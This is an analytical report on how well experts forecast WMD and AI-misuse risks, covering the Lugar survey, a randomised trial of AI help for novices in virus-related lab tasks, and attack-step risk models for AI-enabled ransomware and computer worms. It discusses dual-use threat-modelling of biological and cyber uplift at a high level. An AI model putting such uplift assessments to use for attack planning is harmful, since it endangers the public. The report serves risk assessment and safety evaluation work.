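In the Iraq and Team B cases, analysts treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment and overestimated the threat. In the Soviet biological weapons case, officials had little evidence and underestimated the threat. Analysts can reduce both errors by asking how likely it is that they would have found evidence if the threat were real.

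### The Lugar survey

Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked 132 specialists about weapons of mass destruction in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. They included former ministers, diplomats, scientists and intelligence officials. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, reported these probabilities:

| Attack somewhere in the world | Five years: average | Five years: median | Ten years: average | Ten years: median |
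|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Major biological terrorist attack | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% |
| Radioactive "dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% |

*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of these attacks had happened by 2024. The survey asked only about chemical attacks by terrorists, so the Syrian government's sarin attack near Damascus in 2013, which killed hundreds of people, does not count.

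A few years without an attack can refute only the most extreme answers. Four specialists had put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 100%, and they were wrong. If the four risks were independent, the five-year averages implied a 39% chance that none of the attacks would happen. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) was therefore mistaken when it suggested in December 2009 that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid.

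The ten-year averages implied a 20% chance of no attacks, and the medians implied 33%. Lugar warned that the risks were not independent and put the combined ten-year risk at up to 70%, leaving at least a 30% chance of none. A decade without attacks would therefore not have been very surprising even if the specialists' estimates were right.

The decade without attacks is still evidence against the survey's averages. A sceptic who had given each attack a 5% chance over ten years would have implied an 81% chance of no attacks, about four times the chance implied by the survey's averages. Someone who had thought the two sets of estimates equally credible should now be about 80% confident in the sceptic's. If the same risks had continued for 19 years, the chance of no attacks would have been about 5% under the survey's averages and 68% under the sceptic's estimates, a ratio of about 14.

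The decade without such an attack is much weaker evidence about which low estimate is right, because a 1% chance of each attack would make that outcome only about 1.2 times as likely as a 5% chance would. Prevention also complicates the comparison, because Lugar ran the survey to win support for securing dangerous weapons and materials, and securing them may have stopped an attack.

Another question, about how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons within ten years, gave a clearer result. The specialists' median forecast was four, and 60 of the 77 who answered expected between two and five. Only eight expected fewer than two. At most one country did so, North Korea, which tested its first weapon in 2006. Lugar's report describes "substantial agreement" on this question, but the specialists' forecast was far too high.

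Lugar chose specialists whose views he valued and said the survey was not a scientific poll, so it was not a careful test of expert judgement. In an appendix to the later study, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) collect documents that cited the survey. In one, the journalist Carl Bialik argued that arms experts tend to overstate risks, because greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. A news site reported a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act, although Lugar's 70% covered all four kinds of attack.

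The specialists also disagreed widely. Booker and colleagues estimated that the type of attack and the length of time explained only 8% of the variation in the answers. Unusually many answers fell between 50% and 59%, probably because many people wrote 50%. As with the Dutch trainees, some of them may have meant that they did not know.

A few very high answers pulled the averages above the medians for seven of the eight questions about attacks. On the four ten-year questions, the averages would have a Brier score of 0.11 and the medians 0.07 (lower is better). Four outcomes are too few to prove that the median is better. But an AI company that pools estimates of a rare attack will probably get a similar spread of answers. It should look at the median as well as the average, and ask the people with the highest estimates what they know that the others don't.

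## Forecasts about AI capability and misuse, checked against results

The specialists in the Lugar survey were forecasting a decade ahead, but researchers can check some forecasts about AI within months by running the test being predicted. So far, people have overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, and they expected AI to pass written tests years later than it did.

### Predicting a laboratory trial

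*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 to test whether language models help beginners do laboratory biology. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, and nobody taught them any techniques. One group of 76 could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

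The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together, these tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, the skill that most worries people who study bioterrorism.

Before anyone knew the trial's result, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. The table shows their median forecasts, which Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the figures the trial's designers had assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

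| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| The trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The median forecast for the AI group was about five times the result, and the designers' assumption was nearly eight times. Chance is very unlikely to explain errors this large. Even if the true success rate had been 16%, as the superforecasters expected, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than 1%.

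The differences between the groups of forecasters are less certain, because the groups were small. The virologists' median for the AI group was 40%, compared with 20% for everyone else, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). The evidence that superforecasters differed from the two expert groups combined was weaker (p = 0.24). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the forecasters, superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off in more than three-quarters of the samples. They also scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial. The 15 most accurate people were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. None were virologists, though about three would have been if accuracy were unrelated to profession.

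The virologists' forecasts look better when judged on how much AI would help beginners, which a company also needs to know. Their two medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, from 30% to 40%, while the superforecasters' medians imply that the rate would double. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of individual tasks after the trial and estimated that AI raised success on the core tasks by about a third. The virologists may therefore have been the worst at predicting how many beginners would succeed but the best at predicting how much AI would help them. The comparison is rough because dividing one group median by another doesn't give the typical person's estimate of uplift, and the pooled estimate ranges from a 31% fall to a 135% rise.

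So few people finished all three tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The median forecast was a rise from 12% to 27%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The trial is therefore strong evidence that forecasters overestimated how many beginners would succeed, but weaker evidence that they overestimated how much AI would help.

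Other results from the trial suggest that AI did help a little. In the AI group, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

### How the result changed estimates of risk

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 learned the trial's result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

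This change is small compared with how much the forecasters disagreed. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Their answers were much closer together in the second survey, after they had seen the result and each other's forecasts. They may have learned something, but people also tend to agree more after reading the same information.

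The forecasters also said that if a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift for beginners would only about double the risk, which makes sense if most of the risk comes from other sources. The question also covered accidental laboratory leaks, which don't depend on beginners or misuse.

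A researcher who worked on the trial recommends recording predictions in advance, in reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Without them, anyone could have said afterwards that the result was obvious. The trial cost $1.9 million, and a survey of 77 people probably adds little to that.

### Evidence from newer models

After seeing the result, the forecasters predicted what would happen if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. That range is much narrower than the uncertainty in the 2025 result, where only four of 77 people succeeded and the true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 13%.

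A later study of the trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that these forecasts may be too low. It reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and looked closely at one planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this step, the original analysis counted 56 as getting it right. But the models had often given wrong advice, and the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 went on to succeed.

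This matters because many people had attributed the trial's result to tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn only by doing. A better chatbot will help if the barrier is bad advice, but may not help much if it is tacit knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and that the 2025 models coped much worse with poorly written questions. They can't say how many people with a bad plan would have succeeded with a good one, because those who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience as a defence. Both articles come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, so they are not independent of each other.

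A trial of a newer model found no clear benefit, but it didn't include laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study that compared how much the company's Beam model and Kimi K3, an existing model, helped beginners write a plan for rebuilding a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help, but noted that the sample was small and included one extreme result. A study of that size could easily miss a moderate effect.

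Other evidence suggests that AI models help more. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment for its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, notes that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons, and that its assessment therefore concentrates on whether the models can replace or speed up expert researchers. Anthropic's position is a judgement of its models' abilities and doesn't include a success rate to compare with the forecasters' 7%. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but only a repeat of Active Site's trial could score that forecast directly.

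### Predicting progress on written tests

Forecasters expected AI to take longer than it did to match experts on a written virology test. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. They asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants expected this after 2030. Researchers then gave the test to OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already matched the top team by April 2025.

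In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78% of the experts had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They knew what the test demanded, but they could not infer from that how quickly language models were improving.

An older tournament, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, shows the same error on a wider range of tests. It collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

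| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, the superforecasters came closest. One possible explanation for both results is that superforecasters expect less change than specialists do, which made their forecasts more accurate when AI made little difference to beginners and less accurate when AI was improving fast. This explanation also fits the tournament's questions on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air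 captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the specialists' was 0.60 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. As in Tetlock's earlier tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extends the current trend. They also did not beat a forecast of no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend rule.

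An AI company could use the trend rule to check its experts' forecasts of how next year's model will score on a dangerous-capability test. The company can plot the scores of earlier models and ask the experts to justify any forecast that departs from the trend line. The rule would be less useful for forecasting how much practical help a model gives, because there are too few laboratory trials to show a trend.

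### Why people underrated the tests and overrated the help

A better model is enough to raise a test score, but a laboratory result also depends on the person using the model. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in biology benchmarks, using technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this.

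*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. In the laboratory trial, AI raised success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4 times. Both studies used models from about the same period, so the difference comes mostly from the kind of task. A company that measures uplift only with written tasks may therefore greatly overestimate what beginners can do in a laboratory.

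Errors also multiply when people forecast success at several tasks in a row, as they do in the four-factor formula for damage. If a beginner has a 65% chance of completing each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three is 27%, which was the median forecast. If the chance for each task is 37%, the chance of completing all three is only 5%, close to the actual result. Overestimating the chance for each task by less than a factor of two therefore leads to overestimating the chance of completing all three by about a factor of five.

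The trial's designers also misjudged which tasks would be hard. They expected growing cells to be difficult, because researchers usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the beginners without AI managed it. DNA assembly and virus production were harder than the designers had expected. A larger pilot study could have revealed this. For any threat model, a company may likewise learn more from a small test of each step than from another round of expert opinion about the whole.

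Forecasters could also have used earlier trials to predict a small effect. The same review describes an OpenAI study with 100 participants, which found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4, and a RAND exercise, which found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. These results were imperfect guides, because both studies tested older models and looked only at written answers. But Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments, so a modest starting estimate would have been sensible anyway.

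People who haven't used a tool for a task may overrate it too. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A company that wants to know how much its model helps should therefore give more weight to people who have tried the task with it than to people who have only read its answers.

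The two kinds of error can cancel out. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that next year's model will pass a dangerous-capability test, and that passing would triple the number of successful attackers. The analyst should then expect 1.4 times as many successful attackers next year. If the model is actually certain to pass, but passing raises the number by only 40%, the analyst's total is correct although both parts are badly wrong. The mistake will appear only when the model passes and the company prepares for three times as many attackers. Scoring the two parts separately would expose the errors sooner.

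The second part is harder to score because good trials are slow. METR notes that AI companies released four new leading models during the laboratory trial, so the trial's results described models that were already being replaced. Evidence is also limited outside biology. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on an expert workshop, treats as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a model's abilities will help with a particular step of a cyberattack. Risk models of cyber misuse depend on such estimates.

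### Why nobody can score the forecasts of severe harm

Williams and colleagues also asked their experts for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities, including matching the top team on the virology test. Years without such an epidemic would barely help a company tell which figure is right, and the same problem applies to the low estimates of attacks in the Lugar survey.

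If the risk of an epidemic is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.997^10, or 97%. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance is 0.985^10, or 86%. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely would be only 53% confident in the lower one after ten years without an epidemic. It would take about 190 years without an epidemic for that record to be ten times as probable under the lower estimate as under the higher one.

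A single epidemic would be stronger evidence, because it is five times as likely in any given year under the higher estimate. But it would not show that AI was responsible, because the estimate covers accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, and investigators might never agree on where the disease came from.

The estimated benefit of safeguards is just as hard to check. The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. At those rates, the chance of no such event in ten years is 88% without these measures and 96% with them.

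The two surveys allow one check on whether risk estimates rise after an AI breakthrough as experts said they would. The experts in the 2025 study said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team, which o3 did by April 2025. Later that year, the 77 people who predicted the laboratory trial gave a median risk of 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' baseline, although their question covered a slightly broader set of outbreaks. The second group had different members, some of whom may not have known about o3's score, but people may also react more strongly to an imagined breakthrough than to a real one. A company that asks experts how worried they would be if a model passed a certain test should ask the same people again once a model has passed it.

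Short-term accuracy doesn't yet show whose estimates of severe harm to trust. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. Among the 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial, the median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. But the middle half of those 15 estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold difference.

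## Risk models of AI misuse built from expert estimates

Some researchers estimate the risk of a severe attack by breaking it into parts, asking specialists to estimate each part, and calculating the total. They can then check some of the parts against experiments or crime statistics without waiting for an attack, even when they can't test the total.

### Turning an attack into a number

The four-factor formula multiplies the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success usually needs splitting, because an attack can fail at any of several steps. A ransomware gang, for example, has to get into a company's network, take control of more computers, avoid the security staff and lock the files. A modeller estimates the chance of completing each step and multiplies these chances.

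Small errors in the estimates for each step compound when the estimates are multiplied. An attack with seven steps, each with an 80% chance of success, works 21% of the time (0.8^7). If each step has a 90% chance, the attack works 48% of the time. An expert who puts every step at 90% when the true figure is 80% therefore more than doubles the estimate for the whole attack. Likewise, an AI tool that raises attackers' chance of success at each step from 80% to 90% can more than double the number of successful attacks.

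An expert's errors about different steps would partly cancel out if they were independent, but they often have a common cause. Most people who predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial overestimated what beginners could do, and someone who makes that mistake about one step will probably make it about the next.

The steps also depend on each other. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and complete each of seven steps 95% of the time, while the other half complete each step 65% of the time. Then 70% of the skilled gangs' attacks succeed and 5% of the others', which makes 37% overall. Multiplying the average chance of 80% across the seven steps gives only 21%. A modeller can avoid this mistake by asking for the chance of each step among attackers who have completed all the earlier ones. For the seventh step that chance is 92%, because most of the remaining gangs are skilled.

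An attacker may also have a choice of routes. If phishing gets a gang into a network 30% of the time and a software flaw does so 20% of the time, a gang that tries both has a 44% chance of getting in, provided the two are independent. A model makes an attack look harder than it is if it leaves out a route or includes a step attackers can skip.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar formula to compare the danger thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves. They define each step's probability as conditional on the earlier steps, but they use the same figures for every grade of attacker and ignore the links between stages. They chose the attack volumes and success rates themselves, as illustrations. They found too little evidence to calculate a threshold for biological weapons.

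### SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios

Murray and colleagues built the most detailed public example, the SaferAI project that supplied the four-factor formula. They chose their nine scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past, dropped unrealistic combinations such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and kept only attacks they expected AI to make noticeably worse. In their models, current AI increases the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but this is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general because they chose scenarios where they expected an increase.

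For each scenario they first estimated the damage if attackers got no real benefit from AI. Most of the figures came from the previous two or three years, and one specialist reviewed each model. Even this baseline is uncertain, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the larger one is global and includes spending on defence. If AI raised damage by 10%, the extra harm would be $50 billion a year with the first figure as the baseline and less than $2 billion with the second.

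Murray and colleagues tied the estimates to two measures of AI ability, which they chose from more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked the tasks from easiest to hardest so that they could ask what attackers would achieve with an AI system that solves every task up to a given difficulty. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although deception is central to the phishing scenario.

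For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, nine cybersecurity experts provided the estimates, about 50 each. They followed a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer, learn what the others think and answer again. It has four stages:

1. Each expert works alone and gives four numbers for every question: a best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between them. Experts also write down their reasons.
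2. The experts meet online to discuss the points on which they disagree most. Superforecasters lead the discussion.
3. Each expert answers all the questions again, alone.
4. The researchers combine the final answers.

An expert might estimate that a gang using a certain AI model has a 30% chance of getting into a firm's network, give 15% and 60% as the lowest and highest plausible figures, and say she is 80% sure the truth lies between them. Because she chooses her own level of confidence, she doesn't have to work out the limits of a 90% range, a task people tend to do badly.

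The ranges matter because multiplying best guesses can give a total that is far too low. Suppose an expert thinks there are most likely 100 gangs, but that there could be as few as 50 or as many as 1,000. Murray and colleagues' formula for quantities estimates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, which here is 242. If the ranges for attempts per gang and damage per success are just as lopsided, and the three quantities are independent, the expected damage is about 14 times the product of the best guesses.

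The final step is therefore a simulation in which a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. The resulting spread of totals reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Drawing every factor from the same expert keeps that person's answers together, which matters if, for example, they are pessimistic about everything.

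SaferAI stores each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which a change to one figure updates those that depend on it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same tool for setting danger thresholds, with phishing as a worked example, because it can combine different kinds of evidence and take in new evidence as it arrives. A company that ran a small test of one attack step, for example, could see how the result changed its overall estimate.

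### How well the experts knew their own limits

An expert whose estimates are far from the rest of the group's should usually be less sure, unless that expert knows something the others don't. Murray and colleagues tested this by measuring the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's average. One expert, who gave wider ranges when further from the group, had a correlation of 0.8. Another had a correlation of 0.08 and was about as confident when disagreeing with the group as when agreeing. The average correlation was 0.38.

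These correlations don't measure accuracy, since a confident outsider may be right when the rest of the group is wrong. But they show that the width of a range means different things depending on who gives it, so a company that gives more weight to confident experts may just be favoring people who habitually give narrow ranges.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they do, than about the chance of completing a step. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But the quantities also depend on what criminals want and how victims respond, which hacking benchmarks don't measure.

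A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert estimated a factor with AI at a third of the supplied baseline, and another gave identical answers for every level of AI ability. An organiser can catch errors like these by checking the answers before the discussion and asking the experts whether they meant them.

### Language models in place of experts

Nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues tried using a language model to make most of them. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and asked it to make estimates as each one. They compared these simulated experts with real ones by having both make estimates for the ransomware scenario.

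The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of completing a step were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. These differences carried through to the total, and the humans' estimate of how much AI would increase the risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because one model given five descriptions doesn't produce five independent opinions.

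Nobody knows the true values, so the comparison can't show which group was closer. People overestimated how many beginners would succeed in the laboratory trial, so the lower figures may be more accurate. But some of the simulated experts' answers were inconsistent whatever the true values are. They sometimes said that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one able to solve only easier tasks. Unlike the humans, they also did not become steadily more uncertain as the questions moved from existing AI to AI that did not yet exist.

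Strangely, the simulated experts' estimates also made current AI appear to reduce the risk in two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. The language model's written reasons suggested that AI tools might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, which is possible. But the model also tended to replace a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, even one, which can lower the average even when the best guess rises. The baseline of 50 to 1,000 gangs, with a best guess of 100, averages 242. If the estimate with AI were 80 to 160 gangs, with a best guess of 120, the average would fall to 120.

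Eight of the nine scenarios rely on estimates from the simulated experts, with one human specialist checking for implausible values. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), adds that there is too little data on harm from AI to validate such models yet, but that a clear number at least allows a later check. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and annual losses barely change, someone will have to explain why. That may be hard, because the SaferAI models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, and a company's safeguards may have prevented the rise.

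### GovAI's study of computer worms

Halstead and Righetti, of the research nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studied one scenario in more depth and with far fewer steps in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026). A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from computer to computer, and they cover worms that wipe, lock or corrupt data. They estimate that the two best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage in 2017.

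Both worms appeared within three months of April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the attack tools they used, which the US National Security Agency had developed. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the hard part of making such a worm is writing what they call an elite exploit, which is code that takes control of a computer remotely, requires no action from the victim, gains at least an administrator's powers and works on more than ten million machines. They ask what would happen if AI made that step easy. When one step is much harder than the rest, AI's effect depends mostly on how much it helps with that step. For example, if six steps each have a 90% chance of success and a seventh has 5%, raising the seventh to 50% makes overall success ten times as likely, while making the other six certain would less than double it.

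The model multiplies three things for each of five classes of attacker:

expected damage = capability × willingness × damage

Capability is the chance that the class can launch such a worm, and willingness is the chance that at least one member would launch one within a year if able. These correspond to the older ideas of capability and intent. The model then combines the chances of attack across classes. If three classes have a 10%, 5% and 2% chance of attacking this year, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98), or about 16%. If an attack would cause $10 billion in damage, the expected damage is about $1.6 billion.

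Halstead and Righetti estimated willingness partly from history. Between 1998 and 2005, when computers were much easier to attack, individual hackers repeatedly released worms that infected huge numbers of machines, often for no obvious gain. This is unusually good evidence about intent, because it comes from a period when many people had the capability. They then compared their own estimates with the median answers from their survey:

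| Chance that at least one would launch a damaging worm within a year, if able | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of ten experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State teams of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State teams of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Everyone agrees that some lone hackers would do it, since there may be a million hobbyists and only one has to be willing. They disagree widely about criminal and terrorist teams. Halstead and Righetti give a low figure because criminal groups had the ability around 2008 and held back. For example, the gang behind the Conficker worm infected about ten million computers but never used them for a major attack, because it feared the police. The expert column is weak evidence either way, because only four experts answered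 this part of the survey.

Multiplying capability by willingness is exact only if everyone in a class has the capability or no one does, which Halstead and Righetti assume for simplicity. Suppose a quarter of 10,000 hackers can write the exploit, and each has a one-in-5,000 chance of being willing. The chance that at least one is willing is 86%, and multiplying that by a quarter gives 22%. But the chance that at least one is both able and willing is 39%. Halstead and Righetti say in hindsight that it might have been better to estimate the number of actors separately.

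The survey asked about two versions of 2026. In one, AI had not improved since the survey. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write elite exploits within three months, and anyone could download the AI without safeguards. Respondents had read a 16-page summary of the argument, without Halstead and Righetti's own numbers. The medians from the first wave, with 21 respondents, were:

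| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, no AI improvement | about 12% | 5% |
| The same, if the capability spreads | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, no AI improvement | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if the capability spreads | $67 billion | $33 billion |

In Halstead and Righetti's own model, the first major worm causes roughly $1 billion to $10 billion in extra damage a year. All the methods therefore give estimates of billions of dollars in damage if the capability spreads. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the respondents had all read the same summary, which argued that elite exploits were the main obstacle.

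Damaging worms have cost an average of less than $1 billion a year since 2009, but the respondents' baseline estimates are more than ten times that. The probabilities they gave for extreme damage are probably the reason. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the annual total. Nobody has the experience to tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but the choice between them can change the total by billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti consider the baseline estimates implausible and rely more on their other methods.

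### Whether anyone can score the 2026 forecasts

Although 2026 is nearly over, nobody can properly score these forecasts, because neither of the scenarios they assumed for the year occurred. The first condition failed because AI improved. In tests of one set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced working attack code only twice in several hundred attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview later did so 181 times. The second condition failed because AI models were still poor at writing exploits at the end of 2025, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

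Even if one of the conditions had held, a count of the year's worm damage would not help much in judging which group forecast better. With no AI improvement, the superforecasters put the chance of a $10 billion worm at 5% and the experts put it at 12%, so a year without one would be about 1.08 times as probable under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts'. If the capability had spread, the ratio between their forecasts would be about 1.4.

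The forecasts of when the capability will arrive are easier to judge. The median expert expected it in the early 2030s and the median superforecaster in about 2029 or 2030. After Mythos, Halstead and Righetti wrote that these dates looked conservative, and that they could not rule out that an unrestricted model of that level would already meet the condition. If so, the forecasters, like those who predicted the virology test, expected AI to take years longer than it did. Someone could test the survey's condition by giving moderately skilled hackers three months and a capable model in a closed test network, which would replace the risk model's most important guess with a measurement.

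### Many narrow questions or one direct question

SaferAI asks experts about each step of an attack and calculates the total. A critic of the method argued in 2026 that it would be better to show experts everything known about a new model and ask them directly how much damage it will do.

The main argument for asking experts directly for the total is that multiplying fixed factors leaves out reactions that could change it enormously. If an attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will try it. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. The easiest victims may also run out. An expert who gives one overall figure can allow for these effects, which an estimate of the chance of getting past a firewall leaves out. The critic also doubted that experts can learn much about a model from its scores on two benchmarks, compared with a detailed description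 of what it can do.

SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to think about and agree on, and that older research on elicitation favours splitting questions up. Experts also interpret questions differently. If two people are asked about "the damage from this model", one may picture teenagers sending phishing emails while the other pictures an attack on the power grid, and their answers will differ even if they agree about every fact. A risk model with separate factors shows which factor contributes most to the total, so a company can see where a safeguard would help most.

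The critic did not see easier agreement as an advantage. If experts agree on the parts but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organisers' choice of structure hides that disagreement. This is a strong objection, and SaferAI's simulation doesn't address it, because the simulation measures uncertainty about the model's numbers but not about its structure. However, an expert who estimates the total directly also relies on a structure, which nobody else can inspect. The researchers could add links between factors to their model, but someone would have to estimate those links too.

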